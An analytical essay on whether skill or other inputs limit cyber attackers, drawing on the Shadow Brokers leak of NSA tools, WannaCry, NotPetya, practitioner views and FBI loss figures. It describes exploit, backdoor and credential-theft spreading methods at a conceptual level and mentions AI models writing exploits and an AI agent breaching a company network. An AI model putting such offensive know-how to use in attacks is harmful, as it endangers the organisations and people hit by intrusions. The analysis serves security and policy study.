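# Is skill what limits cyber attackers? Evidence from the leaked NSA tools, WannaCry and NotPetya

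## The question and the Shadow Brokers leak

The Shadow Brokers are an unidentified group who, from August 2016 into 2017, published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The best known is EternalBlue, an exploit, which is working code that uses a software flaw to make a computer do what the attacker wants. Within months, other attackers had built EternalBlue into WannaCry and NotPetya, which broke out in May and June 2017. Each caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

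The episode bears on a dispute about what limits cyber attackers. Skill is the obvious candidate, since few people can find a hidden flaw in Windows and write code that exploits it reliably. Some security practitioners argue instead that attackers run short of exploits, of servers and accounts to work from, and of practised methods well before they run short of talent. The leak was a rough test of this, because one of the most skilled hacking agencies in the world had made the tools for its own use, and now anybody could download them free, including people who could never have built them. AI systems that write exploits raise the same question. Their uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the tools already available, depends on whether the attacker lacked exploits.

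### What an attack needs

Most attacks need several things besides an exploit. The attacker needs initial access, the first foothold inside a victim's network, which may come from an exploit, a deceptive email or stolen credentials (usernames and passwords). The attacker also needs infrastructure, meaning servers, domains, accounts and payment channels. Attacks also require people's time and tradecraft, the practice of choosing targets, staying hidden, keeping control and turning a break-in into money or damage.

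Economists call the input in shortest supply the binding constraint, because only more of that input raises output. In an invented example, a criminal gang has enough exploits each month for 2 attacks, enough reachable targets for 50, enough infrastructure for 30 and enough operators for 10. Every attack uses some of each, so the gang can carry out min(2, 50, 30, 10) = 2 attacks a month, and renting more servers wouldn't change that. If a leak then gives it enough exploits for 1,000 attacks, the total rises to min(1,000, 50, 30, 10) = 10. The 500-fold increase in exploits produces only five times as many attacks, because operators are now the binding constraint. A rival gang that already had exploits for 20 attacks, with everything else the same, would gain nothing from the leak.

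The arithmetic leaves out substitution. Attackers can sometimes make up for a shortage of one input with another. For example, they need very few operators per victim if they release a worm, which is malware that spreads from computer to computer without human action.

"Skill" also covers two different abilities. The skill to make an exploit is the ability to find a flaw and write code that uses it to take control of a machine. The skill to use an exploit is the ability to run that code against a suitable target and do something worthwhile once inside. Anyone who downloads a leaked exploit gets the result of the maker's expertise without having that expertise.

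The slogan "access, not skill" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that most attackers can't make good exploits and rely on other people's. In that case exploit-making skill is scarce, and anything that supplies finished exploits, whether a leak or an AI system, should matter a great deal. Or it can mean that attackers have enough skill both to make exploits and to use them, and are limited by targets, servers and time. In that case even many free exploits should make little difference.

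### From the failed auction to the April release

The Shadow Brokers first posted on 13 August 2016, on the code-sharing site GitHub and on Tumblr. They offered some hacking tools as free samples and announced an auction for the rest. Fortune (2016) reported that week that the samples included exploits for firewalls and network equipment from Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and the Chinese firm Topsec, in files last modified in 2013. The Shadow Brokers attributed the tools to the Equation Group, the name researchers use for a hacking team widely believed to be part of the NSA.

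By 31 October the auction had raised just over 2 bitcoins, about $1,400, from 69 bids, according to Fortune (2016). The low total probably reflects the terms of the auction more than the value of the tools, so it is weak evidence that exploits were not what attackers most lacked. The terms would have put off a serious buyer. The sellers were anonymous, they would end the sale whenever they liked, and losing bidders would not get their money back.

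In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers posted screenshots of their Windows tools, including EternalBlue. Gianpaolo Russo of Indiana University points out that this alerted the NSA to what might come next. The agency had reportedly used EternalBlue for five years. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the agency then warned Microsoft without telling the public. On 14 March Microsoft fixed the flaw with a security update, MS17-010. Microsoft usually credits whoever reports a flaw, but Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) noted that this update credited no one.

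The big releases came in April. On the 8th, according to the security firm mnemonic (2017), the group published the password to an archive of Linux and Unix tools that it had posted in encrypted form the year before. On the 14th, it released three more collections. The Windows one contained EternalBlue, a related exploit called EternalRomance, a backdoor called DoublePulsar, and FuzzBunch, a framework that let an operator choose an exploit, point it at a target and run it.

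EternalBlue attacked SMB, the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. An attacker sent specially malformed messages, and the receiving computer ran the attacker's code. AusCERT's *ESB-2017.0661* (2017), an Australian bulletin on the March update, classed the flaws as remote and unauthenticated, meaning the attacker needed no password. The victim didn't have to click on anything either. EternalBlue then typically installed DoublePulsar, which ran in the core of the operating system and let the attacker load more malware later.

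The exploit thus covered two of the inputs listed above. It also provided initial access to computers whose file-sharing port faced the open internet, but an attacker first needed some other way to reach machines behind a firewall. A former NSA official, quoted in the Washington Post and then by IBTimes UK, said that an attacker with one foothold inside a network could use the exploit to compromise everything else there.

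Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw EternalBlue exploits a month before the public got the tool. On the day of the leak, Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) listed nine of the leaked exploits as already fixed and said that three others did not work on any version the company still supported. For the NSA, EternalBlue had been a zero-day, an exploit for a flaw with no patch available. By the time it leaked, it worked only against computers whose owners had not updated, but there were many of these.

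The tools were also old. In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, a May 2017 essay, Bruce Schneier dated most of the material to around 2013 and thought the Windows tools might be a year or so older. The March update also covered Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016, but mnemonic found no ready-made exploit for either in the files. Anyone attacking those versions would have to rework the code, which takes some of the skill needed to write exploits. A few people had that skill. Samuele De Tomas Colatin, in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, records that users of EXTRABACON, one of the leaked Cisco exploits, modified it to work on newer Cisco software.

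The rest of the package worried mnemonic more than the exploits did. The files included a playbook for breaking into networks, staying there and avoiding notice, along with utilities that deleted single log entries or altered file timestamps. The leak therefore supplied tradecraft as well as exploits. A clean experiment would have changed only one input, so it is harder to tell which shortage the leak relieved. Still, an exploit is a better substitute for the ability to write one than a manual is for experience, because the exploit does the same thing whoever runs it.

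### Who leaked the tools

Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. Schneier reasoned that criminals would have used the tools themselves and that a whistleblower would not have waited three years, so he suspected a state, most likely Russia. But he noted that a state would gain more by keeping such tools secret, and he called all of this speculation. Two years later, he wrote in *Leaked NSA Hacking Tools* (2019) that most people believed the group was a Russian front.

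How the files got out is just as unclear. They may have come from a server the NSA used for staging attacks, possibly after an employee left tools exposed on it. Suspicion also fell on Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who kept a huge number of secret documents at home and was arrested in August 2016. He was sentenced to nine years in July 2019 for keeping the material. That month, Abdollah and Tucker of the Associated Press reported that the authorities had never publicly linked Martin or anyone else to the Shadow Brokers.

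### Who picked them up

On 16 April, two days after the release, mnemonic saw attackers using the exploits to distribute ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. One strain, AES-NI, soon appeared in a version its developer called the "NSA EXPLOIT EDITION". Trend Micro's *Malware Using Exploits from Shadow Brokers Leak Reportedly in the Wild* (2017) put the demand at 1.5 bitcoins, then about $1,900, and described a modest spike in activity that peaked in the week of 17 April. Trend Micro had been tracking AES-NI since February, so its developer had working ransomware before the leak. If the label was accurate, the leak gave the developer a better way to deliver it, much as in the invented gang's case.

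Using the leaked tools took little skill, at least up to the point of getting into a system, because FuzzBunch ran the exploits and there were guides to follow. Matthew Hickey of the consultancy Hacker House said in Threatpost's *NSA's DoublePulsar Kernel Exploit In Use Internet-Wide* that hackers were posting written guides and YouTube videos that walked people through the exploits one by one. Computing's *'Beautiful' NSA hacking tool DoublePulsar infects almost 200,000 Windows PCs* described the people taking up the tools as malware writers "of varying levels of competency".

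DoublePulsar is the best measure of how widely people used the tools, because it responded to a particular network query and researchers could scan the internet for it. By 25 April, mnemonic was relaying a count of more than 200,000 infected machines. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reported that more than 400,000 machines in about 150 countries were infected before WannaCry struck on 12 May. Much of the gap is due to the different dates, since Below0Day's scans in *DoublePulsar Global Implants* (2017) and the Swiss firm Binary Edge's scans, reported by Silicon UK, show the number rising steeply within days.

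| Date in 2017 | Count from | Infected machines |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April | Below0Day | 30,626 |
| 21 April | Below0Day | 56,586 |
| 21 April | Binary Edge, in Silicon UK | 106,410 |
| 24 April | Binary Edge, in Silicon UK | 183,107 |
| 25 April | mnemonic | over 200,000 |
| 26 April | Other researchers, in Below0Day | over 344,000 |
| Before 12 May | Check Point Research | over 400,000 |

Dates do not fully explain the differences, though, since two scanners differed by almost a factor of two on 21 April. The scans also varied in size. Below0Day checked more than five million computers with the file-sharing port open, while Wccftech's *Hackers Are Using Leaked NSA Backdoors to Hack Tens of Thousands* reported that a Phobos Group scan had covered 1.17 million and found 33,468 infections. Microsoft said at the time that it doubted the counts, according to SC Media. The order of magnitude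 is probably right, because several teams scanning separately all found tens of thousands of infections within about a week of the release.

An attacker who infects a machine still has more to do to complete a crime. DoublePulsar only provided a way in, and Check Point Research could not tell whether one attacker or many had installed it. We don't know what people did with most of these backdoors in the following weeks. Some may have been used for espionage, which no scan would reveal. But little ransomware is on record from April compared with the number of backdoors. That is roughly what one would expect if attackers were no longer limited mainly by exploits but by something later in the process, such as operators or a way of making money.

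Currency mining avoided part of that difficulty. A mining program uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker, so there is no ransom to negotiate and the victim need not notice anything. The miner Adylkuzz was exploiting the same Windows flaw before WannaCry did, and in May Cybereason saw a "massive wave" of mining infections, delivered through DoublePulsar, reach several of its customers in Japan. This was a sensible use of the leak for an attacker with many machines and few staff. Later, on 18 May, researchers spotted EternalRocks, which combined four of the leaked exploits with the NSA's own scanning tools and DoublePulsar to take control of computers in preparation for future attacks.

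Symantec's *Buckeye* (2019) traced the espionage group Buckeye's use of a DoublePulsar variant to an attack on a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers released the tool in April 2017. An hour later the group used the same exploit tool on an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec did not name a country behind Buckeye, but Axios linked the group to China, and Check Point's *UPSynergy* (Lechtik and Grossman, 2019) called it an alleged Chinese group.

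The dates rule out the public leak as the source of Buckeye's tools. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar also differed from the published one, with code for newer versions of Windows, and there was no sign that the group ever had FuzzBunch. CERT-EU, the European Union's computer emergency team, was more cautious. Its *Gothic Panda possibly used DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers leak* (2019) says only that the group "may have used" an Equation Group tool. It is still not known how Buckeye got the tools. Symantec thought the group might have captured an NSA attack in its network traffic and rebuilt the tools from the recording. It found less support for theft from a poorly secured server or for a rogue insider.

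If the group did rebuild them, it had much of the skill needed to make exploits and still saved work by copying. Even if it did not, it had some of that skill, since its exploit tool combined one of the flaws that Microsoft fixed in March 2017 with a second Windows zero-day of the group's own, which stayed unpatched until March 2019. The free release seems to have changed little for an attacker of this kind. Symantec recorded the same tool in use between June and September 2017 against targets in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam, a few organisations at a time, as before.

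## What WannaCry and NotPetya show

Like Buckeye, the group behind WannaCry was active both before and after April 2017, but its results changed enormously. This makes WannaCry the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. NotPetya is harder to interpret because the attackers had a second way to spread it and an unusually good way to get into networks in the first place.

### WannaCry with and without EternalBlue

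Symantec first saw WannaCry on 10 February 2017, two months before the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue. The attackers had got into one organisation's network and run a variant of Mimikatz, a widely used program that extracts passwords from a computer's memory. A second program used those passwords to log in to other machines and copy the ransomware across, infecting more than 100 computers within two minutes. From 27 March, a new version appeared at five or more organisations, again spreading by stolen credentials.

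These early attacks took a good deal of human effort. Symantec could follow the commands at one victim, where the intruders installed a backdoor, collected passwords within minutes and left for three days. They returned to scan the network, left for two more days, then came back to map the computers nearby and put WannaCry in place. About 45 minutes later they were copying the backdoor and the ransomware to a second computer, file by file.

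The version of 12 May was largely the same program with EternalBlue added, and it spread without a human operator. According to an FBI affidavit that the U.S. Department of Justice released in 2018, each infected computer tried the addresses on its local network, as well as random internet addresses and their neighbours, and infected any vulnerable machine it found.

| First seen in 2017 | How WannaCry spread | Known victims |
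|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Stolen credentials, within one network | One organisation, over 100 computers |
| 27 March | Stolen credentials, within each network | At least five organisations |
| 12 May | EternalBlue, within and between networks | Over 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries |

In February, WannaCry already spread quickly inside a network, but getting into the next one was slow because the attackers needed a new foothold and new passwords. EternalBlue removed that step. Symantec followed the intruders' commands at one victim, where they spent at least five days. At that pace, a team handling one organisation at a time would have needed almost nine years to get through the 637 NHS organisations that the May version locked out of their devices. This is only a rough guide, because a real team could work on several victims at once and many doctors' surgeries share a network.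 But it suggests that the group had been limited by its operators' time, and that the exploit replaced their work.

Besides adding the exploit, somebody had to write the code that searched for targets. But the group seems to have taken much of the difficult work from others. On 9 May, three days before the worm appeared, the security company RiskSense published source code for the exploit, which its staff had reverse-engineered so that testers could check their clients' systems. BAE Systems, cited in the U.S. Department of Justice affidavit, concluded that WannaCry's developers had probably copied part of this code. The FBI also found that people using a North Korean internet address had been reading about efforts to write such code. The group may have been able to do the work itself, but using other people's code evidently helped it a lot.

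### Wide reach, little money

Estimates of WannaCry's size differ because they count different things. For the first wave, the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) gives more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, while CyberScoop's *Mounting evidence points to North Korean group for global ransomware attack* gives more than 300,000 in over 150. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins estimates that the worm encrypted a couple of hundred thousand systems but reached between 3 and 16 million.

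Hutchins himself caused most of that gap. Before encrypting anything, WannaCry looked up a long domain name written into its code, and it stopped if the domain answered. Nobody had registered the domain until Hutchins did on the evening of 12 May, the day the attack began. After that, the worm continued to spread but no longer locked the computers it reached. The larger estimate therefore measures how far the exploit could carry the worm, while the smaller one covers the damage done before Hutchins registered the domain.

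WannaCry still did serious damage. At least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, suffered disruption. WannaCry locked devices at 34 of them and at 595 doctors' surgeries. The other 46 trusts had trouble mostly because they shut systems down as a precaution or relied on data from an infected neighbour. Five hospitals turned ambulances away. The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the real total at around 19,500, according to the National Audit Office. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, and none paid the ransom.

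Few others paid either. The attackers had not built an automatic way to match a payment with the key to the payer's files, so the victims who recovered their data had to contact the attackers and prove they had paid. A Quartz article cited in the U.S. Department of Justice affidavit put the total takings at less than $100,000, which is under 50 cents for each of the 200,000 encrypted computers.

The attackers do not seem to have expected an outbreak on this scale. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told CyberScoop that they made "obvious operational mistakes" and were still trying to fix errors hours after the release. He said a member of the group might have acted alone for profit, or the group might have been raising money for future hacking with official approval, but he could not verify either theory. If either is right, the attackers made little money from a very powerful tool.

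General incompetence is an unlikely explanation for WannaCry's flaws. Symantec tied the attack to the Lazarus Group, which it also blamed for stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Patient work inside one victim's systems helps in a bank theft, but the authors of a ransomware worm have to give hundreds of thousands of victims at once a working way to pay and a key in return. EternalBlue helped the group spread WannaCry, but not control it or collect the money.

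### How NotPetya got in

NotPetya broke out on 27 June 2017 through M.E.Doc, a program that Ukrainian businesses use for accounts and tax. Cisco's security research team, Talos, investigated on site with access to the maker's logs and code. Talos reported in *The MeDoc Connection* (2017) that someone had stolen an M.E.Doc administrator's credentials. The attackers used their access to hide a backdoor in three official updates, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The backdoor sent them each customer's company registration number and email passwords, and it let them run any program on the customer's computer.

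On the day of the attack, an intruder logged in to M.E.Doc's update server, gained administrator access and redirected the server's traffic to a rented machine. For about three hours and twenty minutes, computers that checked for updates could receive NotPetya. The intruder then restored the original settings, and somebody wiped the rented machine that evening.

The first doctored M.E.Doc update has the same date as the Shadow Brokers' release of the Windows tools, so the attackers almost certainly got into M.E.Doc without help from that release. That access was the most valuable thing they had. Cisco Talos reported that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used the program. Its researchers thought the attackers had "burned a significant capability" by using the access so visibly. They judged, with moderate confidence, that nobody would have done so unless they already had comparable access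 to the most important targets or could easily get it.

Opinions of NotPetya's quality differed widely at the time. A commentator in SC Magazine's *Petyawrap is WannaCry's honey badger upgrade* thought a decent developer and an IT administrator could have put something like it together in a week or two. ESET's Anton Cherepanov, quoted in Dark Reading's *Updates to NotPetya Lead to Server Seizure at Ukrainian Software Firm*, called it "a thoroughly well-planned and well-executed operation". The commentator was judging the malware, which combined existing exploits and tools, while Cherepanov was judging the months of work inside M.E.Doc. Both may well be right. If so, the work inside M.E.Doc took the most tradecraft, and no leaked exploit could have replaced it.

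### What the exploits added to NotPetya

Once inside a network, NotPetya could spread through the leaked exploits or with stolen passwords. Cisco Talos (2017) found that it used EternalBlue against Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008, and EternalRomance against older versions such as Windows XP. NotPetya extracted passwords with a tool similar to Mimikatz, then used them with two ordinary Windows administration tools, PsExec and WMI, to run itself on other machines.

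Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) explains that the March patch blocked only the exploits. If an administrator had logged in to an infected computer, NotPetya could steal the password and use it to infect fully patched machines elsewhere in the company. Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya did not search the internet for victims. According to the Slovak security firm ESET (2017), it reached companies abroad through their private network connections to branches or partners in Ukraine. Microsoft counted more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and found infections in 64 other countries.

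It is unclear how many machines each method infected, but earlier attacks in Ukraine give some idea. ESET attributed NotPetya to a group it called TeleBots. Between January and March 2017, this group broke into another Ukrainian software company, used the company's connections to enter several financial institutions, and pushed ransomware to their computers with stolen credentials and PsExec. On 18 May, ransomware called XData arrived through M.E.Doc itself and spread in the same way, without the leaked exploits. It stayed mostly in Ukraine and got little attention. ESET suspected it was either a failed attempt or a rehearsal.

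XData and NotPetya thus shared a way in and a credential-stealing method, and only NotPetya had the exploits. But this comparison is much weaker evidence than the one for WannaCry that the exploits explain the whole difference in damage. Far fewer computers may have received XData to begin with, since it spread so little that ESET at first assumed the attackers had relied on deceptive messages to M.E.Doc users. NotPetya also used WMI, which XData did not, and it overwrote the code that starts a computer. The Finnish security firm F-Secure, in *NotPetya is Full of Bugs and Questions*, considered the leaked exploits much less important to NotPetya than to WannaCry. That seems right, given that NotPetya could spread through a patched network without them.

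NotPetya's developers put some skill into adapting the leaked tools. Cisco Talos found that they had changed a few bytes of DoublePulsar, the leaked backdoor, so that public scanners and network defences would miss it. Igal Gofman of Microsoft called the spreading steps "sophisticated and well tested". Other parts were careless, such as the file encryption, where ESET found mistakes that made recovery even harder.

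Cisco Talos concluded with high confidence that NotPetya's purpose was destruction, although it displayed a ransom demand. ESET showed that the attackers had altered the disk-locking code in a way that left them unable to supply a working key. The email provider also closed the only address victims could use to prove they had paid. NotPetya was therefore simpler than WannaCry in one respect, because an attacker who wants only to cause damage needs no payment system and little beyond the ability to reach many machines.

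Even so, NotPetya may have spread further than the attackers wanted. ESET believed that they underestimated its spread and that it "went out of control". Fortune (2018) reported that Russia, when it denied responsibility, pointed to infected computers in its own country.

### The possibility of earlier access

Andy Patel of F-Secure suggested that NotPetya's spreading module was "probably already in development in February", two months before the public release of the NSA tools. If the module already contained the NSA exploits then, its developers must have had them privately, as Buckeye had its own version of DoublePulsar. In that case, the leak would have mattered less to NotPetya.

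The evidence does not establish that NotPetya's authors had the exploits before they leaked. Patel relied on dates stamped into some of the module's components, and he added in a footnote that these had no bearing on when the authors added the exploits. Infosecurity Magazine's *NotPetya Development May Have Started Before EternalBlue* reports an F-Secure colleague's explanation that the exploit code sat in the main file, which was dated June. Another colleague noted that the authors had closely fitted their own code to the exploits and tested the two together, but two months was enough time for that. TeleBots' attacks early in the year relied on stolen credentials, which is also slight evidence against early possession, although a state agency might have been saving its best tools. The simpler explanation is that the authors started on a spreading tool in February and added the exploits once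 they were public.

### What NotPetya cost

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to replace tens of thousands of computers and servers and estimated its costs at up to $300 million. Merck, the American drug maker, stopped production and had to borrow vaccine from a US government stockpile. It reported losses of $300 million for one quarter and forecast about the same for the next, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. By then, the security firm Cybereason had counted $1.2 billion in losses across all the companies that had reported them.

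The usual figure for NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion, a White House estimate publicized by WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). Later figures for six of the largest corporate victims, including $870 million for Merck, add up to about $2.3 billion, so more than three-quarters of the estimate must come from everyone else. This is possible, because thousands of smaller firms never published their losses, but the total is better treated as an order of magnitude than as a measurement. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) quotes ESET's figure that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. That figure probably refers to infections, not money, since the biggest published losses were at multinationals.

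### Who the attackers were

In May 2017 it was not obvious that a state had made WannaCry. On 15 May Neel Mehta, a researcher at Google, noted that an early version shared code with malware used against banks. A week later Symantec called it "highly likely" that the Lazarus group was responsible, but added that the attack looked more like ordinary cybercrime than a state campaign. Critics thought even this was premature, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Claims Further Lazarus Links but Critics Disagree*. The think tank ICIT dismissed the report as a "distraction", in the words of Healthcare IT News' *Symantec cites links between WannaCry ransomware and Lazurus*. Others blamed "script kiddies", amateurs who run other people's code, because the payment system was broken.

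The critics had a point, because attackers copy each other's code, but the FBI had better evidence. Its investigators found no sign that the source code of the earlier versions had ever been public, which made it likely that the same people had written all three. They also traced a control server for the second version to North Korean internet addresses. In September 2018, the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* announced charges against the programmer, Park Jin Hyok. The criminal complaint largely ended the argument over who was responsible, though it was not a verdict.

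There was less dispute over who was behind NotPetya. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) alleges that four of them developed parts of NotPetya and that the other two worked on deceptive emails and reconnaissance for other operations. No court has tested these accusations either.

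### How far the two cases generalise

If the attributions are right, both attacks came from state teams that already had malware developers, servers and experience of breaking into networks. The leak gave them one thing they lacked when they already had most of the rest. Neither case is direct evidence of what an unskilled criminal could do with the same download. WannaCry comes closer, because the May version required so little of its operators that experienced observers took it for amateur work, but a practised group had made the ransomware inside it.

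WannaCry and NotPetya are famous because they were so destructive, so anyone who judged the value of a free exploit from them alone would greatly overestimate it. A fair sample would include everyone who used the leaked tools. Most of those people seem to have achieved much less, since little visible harm followed the mass DoublePulsar infections of April 2017.

Both attacks also depended on unpatched computers, WannaCry entirely and NotPetya only where it spread through the exploits. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running a version of Windows that was unpatched or that Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a free patch had been available for two months, and the NHS's own IT body had sent out alerts in March and April. The National Audit Office found that this body had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack,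 and none had passed. The same exploit would have achieved far less against organisations that installed updates within a few weeks. Some owners never installed them. MalwareTech noted that in September 2026 a computer left listening on the file-sharing port would still detect WannaCry looking for new machines.

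## What practitioners say limits attackers

WannaCry and NotPetya are only two attacks, and both were unusual. People who run, study or fight intrusions for a living have seen far more, and several argue that attackers seldom lack new exploits. They disagree about what attackers do lack, and about how many more people would attack if attacking were easier.

### What a state hacking force needs

More than 40 states have set up military hacking units, but few seem to use them much. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, studies why. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022), he listed five things such a unit needs, ranking people first: people, exploits, a toolset, infrastructure and an organisational structure. In Hear This Idea's interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, which seems to date from early 2025, he called exploits "perhaps the least important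 component".

This ranking supports the view that exploits matter less than most people assume, but it weakens the view that skill also matters less. Smeets's "people" include bug hunters, developers and operators, as well as linguists, lawyers and analysts who can predict how staff at the target will react. He says some countries believe a six-week course can produce an operator, while others have concluded that it takes at least a year. Testing tools also takes skill. Smeets quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks it is harder to know what a tool will encounter inside a target, and how to handle it, than to find a flaw.

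The ranking applies to demanding attacks, in which a military unit has to produce a particular effect on a particular system at a set time. Smeets compares this to stealing a handbag from one specific moving car at 2 p.m. He compares an attack where the target and timing don't matter to smashing the window of any car parked on a dark street, and says one hacking course is enough for that kind of attack.

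Smeets's interviewer raised WannaCry and NotPetya as counterexamples, and pointed out that North Korea had done nothing on WannaCry's scale since. Smeets agreed that the damage would probably have been more limited without the leak, but said attackers had often caused serious harm without any zero-day. This is a weak answer because EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day when WannaCry used it. An attacker who can manage without zero-days may still badly need working exploits for known flaws.

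Smeets relies partly on *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016), a security conference talk about defending networks against state hackers. Rob Joyce gave it in January 2016, when he ran the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations. According to The Register (2016), he said that it was "not that common" for states to rely on zero-days, and that "persistence and focus" would get an attacker into a big corporate network without one. Attackers commonly got in through known flaws that the owner had not patched. Fortune (2016) quoted him as attributing the agency's success to "knowing that network better than the people who set it up".

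Schneier's *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense* lists the six phases of an intrusion from Joyce's talk. The attacker studies the target, breaks in, secures a way to stay, installs tools, moves to other machines, and then collects data and sends it out. An exploit is mainly useful for breaking in, though it can also help the attacker move between machines, as EternalBlue did.

Joyce was well placed to know how often states need zero-days, but his unit had more skill and patience than almost any other attacker. His talk is good evidence that a very capable team can do without zero-days. It is much weaker evidence that an unskilled team could, because such a team can't make up for a missing exploit by knowing the victim's network better than its owners do. The NSA evidently still valued zero-days, since it reportedly had EternalBlue at the time. Smeets cites an estimate by Jason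 Healey of Columbia University that the US government was keeping "probably dozens" a year.

Even if exploits are rarely the bottleneck, AI might help attackers in other ways. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan says that in 2019 and 2020 he went through the steps in Joyce's talk and concluded that AI could, in theory, help with every one. He thinks the case has become much stronger since Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws and write exploits for them.

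Joyce has also come to see AI as a serious help to attackers. *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (Joyce Cyber, 2026) reports that he said in March 2026 that AI-enabled attacks were already happening and working. *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that by August he was calling one incident, in which an AI agent got into a real company's network, a "watershed moment". This is consistent with his 2016 talk, because if attackers mainly lack capable people, software that does those people's work eases the shortage.

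Smeets was undecided about how much AI would help find exploits. He worried more about extortion. Criminals used to steal gigabytes of files in languages they couldn't read, but he said AI now lets them quickly work out which ones a victim would pay to keep private. He admitted that hard evidence for this was missing. He said he would change his view of AI's importance if military hacking units frequently used systems that could do a mid-level engineer's job.

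### Criminals who already have enough

The security researcher Joshua Saxe made a similar argument about attackers in general in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* (2026). He wrote that most of them already get what they want through phishing (deceptive messages), stolen passwords reused on other sites, and known flaws. A model that finds new flaws therefore solves a problem few of them have.

To support this, Saxe pointed to chatbots, cloned voices and faked videos, which are now almost free and need no special skill. If better tools automatically led to more attacks, there should have been a flood of scams and disinformation, but he thought there had been far less than people predicted. He expected new exploits to catch on even more slowly, because using them against real targets takes "significantly more skill and infrastructure" than expanding a phishing business with AI.

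This last point fits badly with the slogan "access, not skill". Saxe says that most attackers don't need new exploits, but also that many would struggle to use them. If so, the skill to use exploits is still scarce, and criminals get by because easier methods work. An AI system that could both find a flaw and carry out the attack would remove the difficulty of using exploits, which his comparison depends on.

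Google told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that exploits were the most common way in among the intrusions it observes. This seems to contradict Saxe's evidence and is a good reason not to dismiss exploits, but it does less to weaken his argument, because he counts exploiting known flaws among the methods attackers already have. Google's cases are also not a random sample of cybercrime, and they would leave out most scams, which don't involve a break-in.

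Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, three other security practitioners, say in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) that AI is finding bugs faster than anyone can fix them and that exploit development is accelerating. They may well be right, but Saxe doubts that a shortage of exploits was holding attackers back.

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, shares Saxe's view of what criminals want. He wrote on MalwareTech in September 2026 that most of them take the easiest route, which usually means buying a service. One such service is crypting, which disguises malware so that antivirus programs miss it. The 24 crypting sellers that Recorded Future studied compete on reputation, price and how quickly they promise to disguise a program again after an antivirus product catches it. Similarly, some ransomware groups supply the malware and leave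 the attacks to affiliates.

Hutchins also described how widely criminals had spread malware without exploits. Emotet, a network of hijacked computers, had infected 1.6 million systems by the time it was taken down in January 2021. It spread by stealing each victim's emails and contacts and sending malicious messages in the victim's name, later also as replies within real conversations.

Hutchins thinks most attackers have not adopted generative AI. In Expel's podcast episode *AI malware*, he said that those who had were mostly using it to write code a little faster. He has spent over a decade analysing criminals' systems from the inside. He also distrusts the headlines, with some reason. News sites spent weeks covering PromptLock as "the first AI-powered ransomware", but it turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

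But the market Hutchins describes exists partly because skill is scarce. If every criminal could easily disguise malware, fewer would pay someone else to do it. The market lets one skilled seller supply many unskilled buyers, much as the NSA leak supplied attackers with tools for free. For a criminal who can already buy a good service, AI mostly saves money and time. It could help much more when a criminal has no money or contacts, or isn't trusted by the sellers. The sellers may also use AI, so that their customers benefit without using it themselves.

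### What the crime figures show

One reader replied to Saxe that the flood of scams had in fact come, citing a rise in US internet-crime losses from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Both figures match the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which adds up the losses people report to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
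|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise in losses, because they had already more than doubled in the two years before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Losses grew by about 57% a year between 2020 and 2022, and by about 27% a year over the next three years. AI may still have raised the later figures, since nobody knows how much losses would have grown without it.

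For 2025 the FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of total losses. The true share from scams that used AI could be higher, because victims often can't tell that a chatbot wrote the messages they received. It could also be lower, because the count includes any complaint that mentions AI, even if the scam only advertised a fake AI trading program.

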